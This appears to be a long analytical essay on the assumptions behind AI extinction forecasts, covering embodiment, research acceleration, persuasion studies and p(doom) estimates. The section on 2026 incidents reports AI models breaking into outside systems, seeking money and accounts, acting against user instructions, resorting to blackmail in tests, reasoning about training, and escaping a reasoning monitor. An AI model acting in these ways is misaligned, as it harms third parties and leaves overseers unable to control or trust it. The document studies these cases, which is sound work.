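Bareis and colleagues set out to find the unstated assumptions in peer-reviewed work on the subject. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for works in English that mention AI together with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue". They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and cut the remaining 188 to 110 by reading the abstracts. They dropped another 29 after reading the papers themselves. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 that were left, with a coding sheet based on three questions:

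- How do the papers' authors define AI, link it to existential risk and understand risk?
- How do they treat time, probability and plausibility?
- Which material, institutional, economic and social conditions do they discuss?

On the first question, Bareis and colleagues found a strong tendency towards anthropomorphism. Many authors define AI as a competitor of human beings and measure its progress by the Turing test or contests at chess and Go. A considerable proportion bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tend to assume, without showing how, that machines will acquire these. At this point the subject often changes from AI to AGI, which the papers rarely define. Bareis and colleagues suggest that AGI is better understood as a mindset than as a theory. Their answer to the second question mostly concerns the authority that numerical forecasts acquire.

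On the third question, almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment or politics on which AI depends. Most present AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. One of the few exceptions, a paper by Leggett, compares AI that has escaped control to the corporate economy, which already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, a return on capital.

The finding on consciousness weakens the awakening stories, but Bareis and colleagues seem to go too far when they also object to definitions based on what a system can do. They quote Dung, who writes that a dangerous system would presumably have to surpass humans at things like planning, persuasion and hacking. That description attributes no feelings to a machine and is close to what a regulator would want to measure.

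Their complaint about missing conditions is better founded. A machine with the goal of getting rid of people would still need electricity, spare parts and someone or something to do repairs, and a projection that omits these needs leaves out a difficult step. But including social conditions would not always make the projections less worrying. Competition between firms is a social condition, and Hendrycks argues that it is the main cause of the danger.

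The review's method is interpretive, and another team might have coded the papers differently. It reports findings as "many papers" or "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, so readers cannot tell whether consciousness appears in 20 of the papers or 60. The search predates all the evidence from 2026. It also excluded books, blogs and forums, where people on both sides do much of their arguing. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, for instance, appeared a year later and would not have qualified anyway. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases do not cover every view in the field, and observe that critics of the projections seem to publish elsewhere. Their results describe one body of literature fairly well, but the best version of the argument may address points which that literature leaves out.

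### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will depend on what firms, professions and governments do with it. This is what they mean by "normal". They still consider AI important, and compare it to technologies such as electricity and the internet.

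Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the difference between inventing a technology and using it. New methods may arrive quickly, but people have to turn them into products, and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, rules and caution slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform economies over decades, which would leave time to notice problems and correct them.

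Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A system may be able to run a company's finances but not have the passwords. In the classic thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips converts the world into them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system so bad at interpreting instructions would have failed at smaller jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They trust limited permissions, monitoring and audits more than attempts to give a machine perfect goals.

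Some writers answer the worry about competition with the example of self-driving cars. Waymo moved slowly and is still on the road, while Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents. In that market, carelessness was bad for business. The example works because a car crash is visible and the public knows whose car it was, so it is weaker evidence about harms that are hard to trace.

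Their account challenges the assumption that capable systems will lead to loss of control, and it matches how most technologies have spread. But giving a system large jobs after it has done well in small ones is a good safeguard only if it behaves the same way in both. A machine that could recognise tests could pass every one and still behave differently in a larger job. The forecast of slow adoption also fits AI companies less well than hospitals or banks, because AI companies can use a new system in their own research the day it works, and that research is where a runaway process would start.

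### Thorstad's objections and the figures from 2026

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against such a process in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). As Bareis and colleagues quote him, the hypothesis involves sustained growth, exponential or faster, until machines exceed humans in intelligence "by as much as humans exceed mice". He considers this an extraordinary claim that lacks extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress also needs several inputs at once, so a shortage of one can slow it. And physical limits eventually stop engineers from making transistors smaller.

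In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026, the loss (strictly, the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast.

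This is hard to reconcile with the idea that returns had already begun to diminish. It does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun, partly because the steep part of OpenAI's curve covers less than a year and partly because loss is not a direct measure of intelligence. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic and noted that loss does not capture the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

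There may also be a fairly ordinary explanation for it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, two years of normal human research could pay off all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, the curve should flatten again once OpenAI catches up, and the next year of data will be a good test.

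A METR report of 5 November on Anthropic's research bears more directly on machines improving machines, the subject of Thorstad's argument. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the main finding that Anthropic's systems improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution to the research was probably the main reason the pace has lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

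Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, calculated what doubling the pace of progress would require. A system's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. If better methods account for the whole speed-up, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times as fast allowing for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress varies with the square root of labour when computing power stays the same, so two to three times the progress needs four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas have become harder to find in the meantime. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at around 12.

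One of Thorstad's premises is thus part of Cotra's calculation. Ideas do get harder to find, but AI has so far supplied extra labour faster than the difficulty has grown. Whether it can go on doing so is the real disagreement, and several people have questioned how much of the speed-up AI deserves credit for:

- Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.
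- The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress had a similar doubling in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may be the same one-time gain arriving later.
- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures of capability. The fourth showed none. It comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

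In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes between reaching fully automated AI research sooner and getting an explosion once it arrives. He finds the evidence for the first strong. He finds the evidence for the second moderate, because a doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any large speed-up, but such a shortage could still arise later. In a revised version six days later, he emphasized more strongly that the evidence had also made an explosion more likely.

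Outsiders cannot settle much of this, because the published report leaves out most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative. Based on the public evidence, Thorstad's objections look weaker as a forecast of the next few years than they did in 2024, though the physical limits he describes remain. He also disputes a stronger claim than loss of control requires, that machines will become as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. People could lose control if AI capabilities only improved faster than oversight, which could happen even at a steady pace if oversight improved slowly enough.

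### What AI systems have done so far

The behaviour of real systems in 2026 provides some evidence for the other premises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites or worked around access restrictions. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than four security incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

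In those incidents, which Anthropic analysed at length in September, models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time. The incidents strongly support the premise that capable systems act towards goals, at least within a task.

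The incidents also support a modest version of the premise about training. Anthropic did not want its models to harm outsiders, yet the models showed what the company calls recklessness and tended to explain away signs that their targets were real. However, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. One model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, although reruns suggest this was partly luck. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

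Instrumental convergence gets only narrow support. In the most serious incident, the model tried to obtain money and accounts because it needed them for the next step of its exercise. This is resource-seeking as an intermediate goal, much as Omohundro described it, but limited to what the exercise seemed to require. A system that accumulated resources for unspecified future use, or resisted shutdown to keep working, would be much better evidence for the projections.

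Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and Anthropic agrees. But the people in charge believed the isolation was in place, and limited permissions protect people only if they know which permissions they have given.

In October, Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deception, described a different kind of behaviour. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its present actions will affect later training. For example, it may consider that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future versions. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the test environments did not mention training.

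A system that behaves well during training only to protect goals it will pursue afterwards has to reason in this way. Such reasoning is also a step towards one of Bostrom's five intermediate goals, keeping one's goals unchanged. The observation therefore makes it harder to dismiss the scenario as beyond current systems. It does not show that training produced the wrong goals, since GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit came from training that rewarded elaborate reasoning about what would earn a high score. If so, training encouraged a way of thinking that its designers may not have intended, whether or not it also produced the wrong goals.

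Such evidence depends on the reasoning that a model writes out, which may not reflect what determines its actions. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

Other cases come closer to the independent goals that the projections describe. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models acting against a user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. In earlier tests, models resorted to blackmail in fictional situations, which many readers took as a demonstration of instrumental convergence. However, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company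 now believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself.

On that explanation, the model was imitating a familiar character and had not worked out that staying in operation would serve its goals. Doomsday stories may therefore have contributed a little to the behaviour they warn about. If bad examples cause the behaviour, better training material should reduce it, and Anthropic says that its newer models no longer behave this way. But if self-preservation follows from having almost any long-term goal, changing the examples will not help for long.

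Anthropic's tests before release did not show that its models would behave as they did in the security incidents. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. In a simulated version of an exercise with no permitted solution, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the model in the worst incident. Oversight and training are both improving, but Anthropic still describes it as an open research problem to build tests that show how a system will behave once people are using it.

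## The assumption that intelligence does not need a body

The models that gained access to other organisations' computers in 2026 had no hands and no life to protect. Some philosophers and cultural theorists think that people who warn about AI pass over this lack of a body too quickly. Their objection is hard to assess, because it bears on three claims that people often merge:

- Intelligence can exist without a living body.
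- A system without a body can still gain power over the physical world.
- What matters in a human being is information processing.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A chess program may be narrowly intelligent and control nothing outside the board. A person may expect machines to outwit everyone and still think that a human life is far more than the information in a brain. Projections of loss of control depend on the claims about intelligence and power. The claim about human beings matters mainly for the older promise of mind uploading, which Geraci connects with a dualism of mind and body.

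### The editorial in *AI & Society*

*Artificial thinking and doomsday projections* (White, Brandt and colleagues, 2023), an editorial in the journal *AI & Society*, objects in its abstract that doomsday appraisals imply "the engineered divorce from reality of sublime human embodiment". In other words, anyone who imagines a thinking machine taking over the world assumes that thought doesn't need a body, even though the body keeps human thought in touch with reality.

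The editorial is an exchange of opinions between Jeffrey White, Dietrich Brandt, Jan Söffner and Larry Stapleton. They present no data, and none of them argues directly for the sentence in the abstract. A reader has to piece together the argument for it from their separate contributions, mostly from Söffner's.

White, a philosopher, opens his editorial by reading Yudkowsky as worried mainly about self-aware systems. He takes from Hendrycks the idea that competition will teach AI to preserve itself, after which it "begins to want a piece of the future". An argument about missing bodies is most damaging to projections like this, in which AI becomes aware. But Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the biologist's sense, and the argument Yudkowsky later made with Soares doesn't require awareness. The editorial therefore responds to a weaker version of the danger than it could have chosen.

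Stapleton, who works on information systems, calls himself an "AI centrist". He doubts that AI will ever have feelings as people understand them, and expects his future robot vacuum cleaner to clean his floor wonderfully but not to love him. He sees this as good news, because if machines cannot share people's empathy and physical presence, automation may leave people more time for both. He has seen a bank automate part of its bereavement service, which freed its staff to care for grieving families in a way they could not before. This is one anecdote, without figures, but his view shows that a person can accept the point about bodies and still be fairly cheerful about AI. He is less persuasive when he relies on society's long record of handling threats, even existential ones, because only a society that survived can have such a record.

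### Not-not-thinking

Söffner, a cultural theorist, thinks ordinary language has no word for what AI does. He considers thinking an experience, so it would be wrong to say that a machine without experience thinks. But it would also be wrong to say that it doesn't think, because it produces the results that people reach by thinking. He calls the machine's activity "not-not-thinking".

He developed the idea in *Meaning–thinking–AI* (Soeffner, 2023), where his name is spelled differently. The Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, assesses whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's, not what, if anything, the machine experiences. Söffner runs the test in reverse, using machines to judge theories of thinking. A theory might define thinking as manipulating symbols, forming mental representations or reflecting on one's own operations. If software can do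 the same without experiencing anything, he argues, the theory has left out something essential, so every success of AI eliminates another theory of thinking.

The theories that survive concern what Söffner calls *Sinn*, a German word for sense, meaning, direction and purpose, and also for the feel a person has for a skill. He points out that music in the cabin makes no difference to how a self-driving car drives. People begin with meaning and learn signs later. Babies babble with emotion and rhythm well before their words have content. A computer can load a dictionary and a grammar in seconds, but it has only the signs.

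The reverse test works only if the software experiences nothing, and Söffner has no independent way to establish this. He concedes that it would be hard to tell a conscious machine from an unconscious equivalent. Functionalists, who define a mind by what it does, could conclude from the same successes that the machine thinks.

Söffner's more original argument, in the editorial, comes from the experience of speaking. A person who starts a sentence usually doesn't know how it will end, but feels how to go on, and starts to stutter when something feels wrong. Söffner thinks this feeling explains why people can speak meaningfully after hearing comparatively little language, while language models need enormous amounts of text. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) puts the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at about 200 billion words, equal to the lifetime reading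 of 4,000 average people.

The gap in data is real, but feeling is only one possible explanation for it. Evolution may have prepared human brains for language, and children also learn by handling things and dealing with people. A language model builds its sentences piece by piece, calculating at each step which continuations fit. If the feeling steers a speaker towards a continuation that makes sense, the model has some substitute for it, though an inefficient one. Söffner's argument may well describe how people speak, but it does not show that feeling is necessary for producing sentences that make sense.

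Söffner sees a danger in mistaking not-not-thinking for thinking. When a language model "hallucinates", for example, it produces what is most probable given its texts instead of what is true. People also invent things, but they use fiction to explore how human beings might live, while the model's inventions reflect only other texts. He fears that once readers can no longer detect such inventions, they will take them for their own reality. He sees a similar mistake in attempts to remove every "bias" from AI, which treat values as errors in a calculation. Someone still has to choose which values remain, and may then present that choice as objective.

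### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

Much of the criticism of this assumption comes from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Marvin Minsky, head of the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a few million stored facts to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought the harder problem was knowing which facts matter at a given moment. Minsky suggested adding descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, with the facts that normally matter in each. But to recognise which description applied, the program would need a further description, and so on without end.

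Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress through skilful coping, the practised and mostly unreflective way they respond to what a situation calls for. In a classroom, a teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners, attends to the marks on the blackboard and opens a window when the room gets too warm, without consulting a list. What seems relevant to a person depends on their needs, size and ways of moving. Dreyfus concluded that a machine could learn to act intelligently in our world only if its programmers gave it a model of "a body very much like ours", including desires, pleasures and pains, and he thought they had no chance of doing so.

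Dreyfus was right about the rules. Engineers did not build today's systems by writing down common sense fact by fact, and language models learn from examples, as he said people do. But they picked up a good deal of common sense without any model of a body. Barandiaran and Almendros note that researchers have declared obsolete the Winograd schema challenge, a test of common sense that was once very hard for computers. Chess is also a problem for Dreyfus's argument. Prospect lists it, along with driving and dribbling a basketball, among his examples of fluid coping, but computers have played it better than people for decades.

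The models most likely got their common sense from texts written by people with bodies. Barandiaran and Almendros write that a language model's ideas of mothers, mice and forests come entirely from traces that people left in writing. The machine may therefore not need a body itself, even if the people it learned from did. Andreas Matthias makes this point against Luka Zurkic in Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*. Matthias asked Microsoft's Copilot how bright red bedroom walls might affect his sleep, and it gave sensible advice even though it has never slept. One answer on a subject that many people have written about is weak evidence, but the principle seems sound.

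Theories of embodied cognition also address the body's role in thinking. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes weak versions, in which the body merely supports thinking, from strong ones, in which it is part of what thinking consists of. Machines that reason well without a body are a problem only for the strong versions, and less of a problem for what those versions claim about physical skill. A system that has read every plumbing manual, for example, may still be unable to fix a tap. In robotics, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that skills come from exploring, handling things and getting feedback rather than from passively taking in data.

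### Whether agency requires life

Some recent arguments go further and hold that real agency or consciousness requires life. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) contrasts a living cell, which continually rebuilds the molecular machinery that keeps it going, with a clock, robot or computer, whose parts somebody else made and assembled. Biologists call the cell's self-making autopoiesis. The paper also describes *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism with no nervous system that learns to stop flinching when touched repeatedly. This suggests that learning began long before brains did, but it does not show that only living things can learn.

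Barandiaran and Almendros turn the idea into three conditions for agency, and use a bacterium swimming towards sugar as their model case:

- Individuality: the system produces or maintains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium builds its own membrane.
- Normativity: its own survival determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad.
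- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself, and not its surroundings, is the source of what it does. The bacterium swims, whereas a drifting speck only moves with the water.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models do not meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, because people build and maintain them and set their training targets. The models partly meet the condition of asymmetry once engineers add memory, planning and tools, since they can then prompt themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is an automaton, a kind of "library-that-talks".

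*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that an embryo builds its own body, while training only adjusts numbers on fixed hardware to meet a target set from outside. This is its answer to a defender of machine minds who might say that training also makes a system grow and that data centres consume energy much as bodies do. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument that consciousness serves to regulate a body that has to keep itself in existence, so a conscious being must have something at stake. On this view, machines would become better candidates for consciousness as they became more like living things.

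Critics of machine minds disagree about what machines lack. Söffner thinks that software can already organise and reproduce itself without being alive, so for him autopoiesis cannot be what machines lack. *From Maps to Metabolism* argues that autopoiesis is exactly what a computer lacks. Their agreement that machines are missing something important would be stronger support for that claim if they also agreed on what is missing.

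### Functionalism and the proofs of 2026

Functionalists think the search for a missing ingredient is mistaken. Barandiaran and Almendros, who reject functionalism as an account of agency, explain its appeal with the example of someone who takes an umbrella because the newspaper forecasts rain. On this view, the inference is the same whether the person saw clouds or read a forecast, so a system that draws it from text is doing the same mental work.

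In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) agree with the embodied tradition that symbols need grounding, a consistent connection to something outside the symbols, but argue that a digital environment can provide it. For example, a program that runs code gets feedback from its environment when the code fails. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argue that a system without a body can have all four. They acknowledge that much of their argument depends on this definition. Readers who think intelligence includes feeling will not accept it. Ma and Narayanan also concede that, in practice, AI will probably become intelligent first in machines with bodies, because digital environments are much poorer than the physical world.

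Events later that year make the concession look too generous. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that in December Anthropic posted a proof, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. Few activities are more clearly high-level reasoning than proving such theorems, and these systems did it without living bodies.

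These proofs count heavily against the view that such reasoning needs a body. Mathematics may still have grown out of bodily experience, as a defender of embodiment can argue. For example, the local smoothing result implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and people probably grasp that problem by imagining the turn. But a model with no bodily experience can evidently use what people wrote down and then go beyond it.

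The proofs do not settle whether the models understand or feel anything. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, and its result does not depend on what the author felt. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks whether any idea of consciousness could fit systems like these, with their fragmented sense of time and fractured selfhood, and finds that the attempt stretches the language of consciousness "to breaking point". If "understanding" means the ability to use an idea correctly in new cases, there is good reason to say the models understand, but if it means an experience, the proofs are little evidence either way.

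### Power without hands

Intelligence on a server is harmless unless it affects something outside. The most direct way to do so is through people, and there is now good evidence that a system without a body can influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the tests of opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a neutral topic.

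The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI system asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

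Speed accounts for much of the difference, so not having to type by hand was, if anything, an advantage for the AI in this setting. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second and included far more checkable claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

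But everyone in the experiment communicated by text, so it did not test AI against human persuaders who could use their faces, their voices or their presence on a doorstep. The effects also faded. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. To have lasting influence, a system would first have to reach people and then keep talking to them.

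A system that can change people's opinions may also still be far from able to control a power station. Ma and Narayanan describe a possible intermediate step, in which an AI agent earns money online by selling code and data services while a cooperative person transfers the money and passes the identity checks. The thought experiment illustrates how a system could acquire resources without a body, but also how much it would depend on its helper. A bank could freeze the account, and the helper could stop helping. The example also assumes that computing and energy cost almost nothing, which is a significant assumption because the agent has to cover its own expenses.

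The evidence therefore supports only part of the claim about power. Systems without bodies can influence people, and in 2026 they got into computers without permission. Nobody has shown that such a system could keep itself supplied and repaired if people opposed it. This is a problem for projections of extinction through loss of control, but not for projections of misuse, in which the people using the system do the physical work.

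### What the critique defeats

The embodiment critique is strongest against projections in which a machine becomes conscious, fears death or wants the world for itself. If wanting and fearing require a living body, these scenarios cannot happen on present hardware. But functionalists reject that premise, and nobody has a test that would settle the dispute.

This objection does not rule out projections that require only competent behaviour directed at a goal. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, compares AI to a nuclear warhead or a runaway train, neither of which has to be alive to be dangerous. In his Daily Philosophy reply, Matthias gives the example of soldiers in an invading army, who may have no need of their own to do what they do and are dangerous precisely because they obey. He expects any threat from robots to come more from their obedience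 to a dictator than from their independence.

The three conditions for agency don't change this. Whether a machine's goals are truly its own matters for deciding who is responsible for what it does, but it matters much less to someone whose computer the machine has broken into. Barandiaran and Almendros left it as an open empirical question whether language models could at least operate "as if" they were agents. The security incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that they can.

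The argument from life weakens one part of these projections by giving some support to sceptics who doubt that a machine's goals will outlast its tasks. An organism that stops looking after itself dies, so self-preservation shapes everything it does. A computer has no such need, which removes one reason to expect a machine to care about its survival when no task requires it. Instrumental convergence would supply another reason, but only for a system with a long-term goal.

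Critics who doubt that machines have minds can be right and still have reason to fear them. Some pessimists even treat AI's possible lack of a body as a reason for concern. *Why They Disagree* includes the argument that superintelligent AI need not be conscious, embodied or anything like a human mind, and that people will therefore fail to recognise or predict what it does. Söffner accepts much the same description. He writes in *Meaning–thinking–AI* that if superior intelligence ended up in the hands of machines, conscious or not, "they will soon be in charge". Barandiaran and Almendros worry that people who dismiss language models as mere statistics will overlook what the systems can do.

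Whether information processing is what matters in a human being is a separate question. The proofs and the persuasion experiments do not address it, because a machine could match everything people do without showing that this is what makes their lives valuable. Embodiment is a strong objection to Moravec's idea that a person survives as a pattern in a computer, but not to a warning of extinction. If only the pattern mattered, and machines could preserve it, the loss of every human body would hardly be a catastrophe. People who fear extinction generally think it would be one, so they are closer to Söffner than to Moravec on this question.

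### People who adapt to machines

Söffner himself fears that people will adapt to AI rather than align it with human beings, because he thinks the history of media shows that people mostly adapt to new machines. The machines then adapt to the changed people, who adapt again, in a cycle with no real aim. As software takes over more activities, automatic routines replace skilful coping, and people become more like automatons. Eventually they would live in a "pre-calculated world" that they no longer understood or governed.

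He supports this with little more than a mention of social media and political debate. Barandiaran and Almendros give a more precise example, autocomplete that has learned a writer's style. A notebook stores what its owner has already thought, but autocomplete suggests the next words while the thought is still forming. The writer accepts a sentence, feels that it is their own, and may never find out what they would have written alone. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms somewhere between the person and the machine. They describe this experience but did not measure how common it is.

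The persuasion experiments include a small case of people adapting to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. They had become more like the AI but not significantly more persuasive. They had volunteered for a contest with cash prizes, so their behaviour shows only how readily skilled people will copy a system that outperforms them.

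Another result from the same experiments supports Söffner's worry about invented facts. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener suspected lying. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This was true of human persuaders as well as AI, so the weakness isn't new, but a machine can make many more claims in the same time.

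Adaptation is not always a loss, which weakens the case for Söffner's fear. People changed their habits to suit writing, clocks and cars, and few would want to undo all of those changes. Stapleton's bank staff also adapted to a machine, and apparently got better at the human part of their job. Söffner offers no way to tell this kind of change from the kind he fears, so almost any new habit could count as confirming his prediction. His prediction is not a doomsday projection in the usual sense, since people would go on living in some comfort. It is closer to the gradual loss of influence that some researchers call disempowerment.

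The decline of human skills through disuse deserves attention partly because it would make it harder to keep control of capable AI systems, which is the more familiar danger. Control depends on people who can check the systems' work, notice when something is wrong and manage for a while without them. If those people lose their skills, oversight weakens even if the machines stop improving. Unlike most of what Söffner describes, this decline could be measured by employers and researchers, who could switch a system off for a week and see whether its users can still do the job.

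## How a probability of doom is produced

People who weigh these assumptions about goals and bodies reach very different conclusions, and many express them as a probability of doom, or p(doom). This number may be one person's judgement, a summary of many people's survey answers, or the product of several probabilities. All three methods rest on judgement because there are no past human extinctions to count, whereas an insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. The results also depend heavily on the exact question.

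### Personal estimates

Most well-known estimates come from interviews and social media posts, where people state a number without showing how they reached it. Axios collected several in September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) added two higher ones, although Klainerman, a mathematician, considers fears of extinction widely exaggerated.

| Who | What might happen | By when | Estimate |
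|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | "The risk", without further detail | Not stated | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
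| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Within three years | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These people are answering different questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier remark in which Amodei gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". People could survive such a catastrophe, so Amodei may think extinction is less likely than Hinton does, even though Amodei's number is higher.

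The period matters just as much. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1.05% a year, because a 98.95% chance of survival each year compounds to about 90% over ten years. If the yearly risk stayed at that level until 2100, the total risk would be about 54%. A 10% chance spread evenly over the whole period to 2100 would be only 0.14% a year. Hubinger did not say that the risk is constant, and it probably isn't if the main danger is the arrival of superintelligence, because most of the risk could then fall within a few years. But without a period, we can't tell whether Hinton is more or less worried than Hubinger.

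Williams's 70% also assumes no regulation. If he thought regulation had an even chance of happening and would remove the danger completely, his overall estimate would be 35%. Many people who quote a p(doom) don't say whether it assumes that governments and companies will respond to the danger.

Differences in definition cannot explain the whole spread. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree and found that many knew little about the central concepts of AI safety. This might mean that experts would worry more if they knew the arguments, or that the people who study the arguments are those who already find them convincing.

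### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can ask many people the same question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, ran the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitations offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views about it.

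In a general question, all participants were asked to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant then received a more direct question, chosen at random from three.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
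| Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
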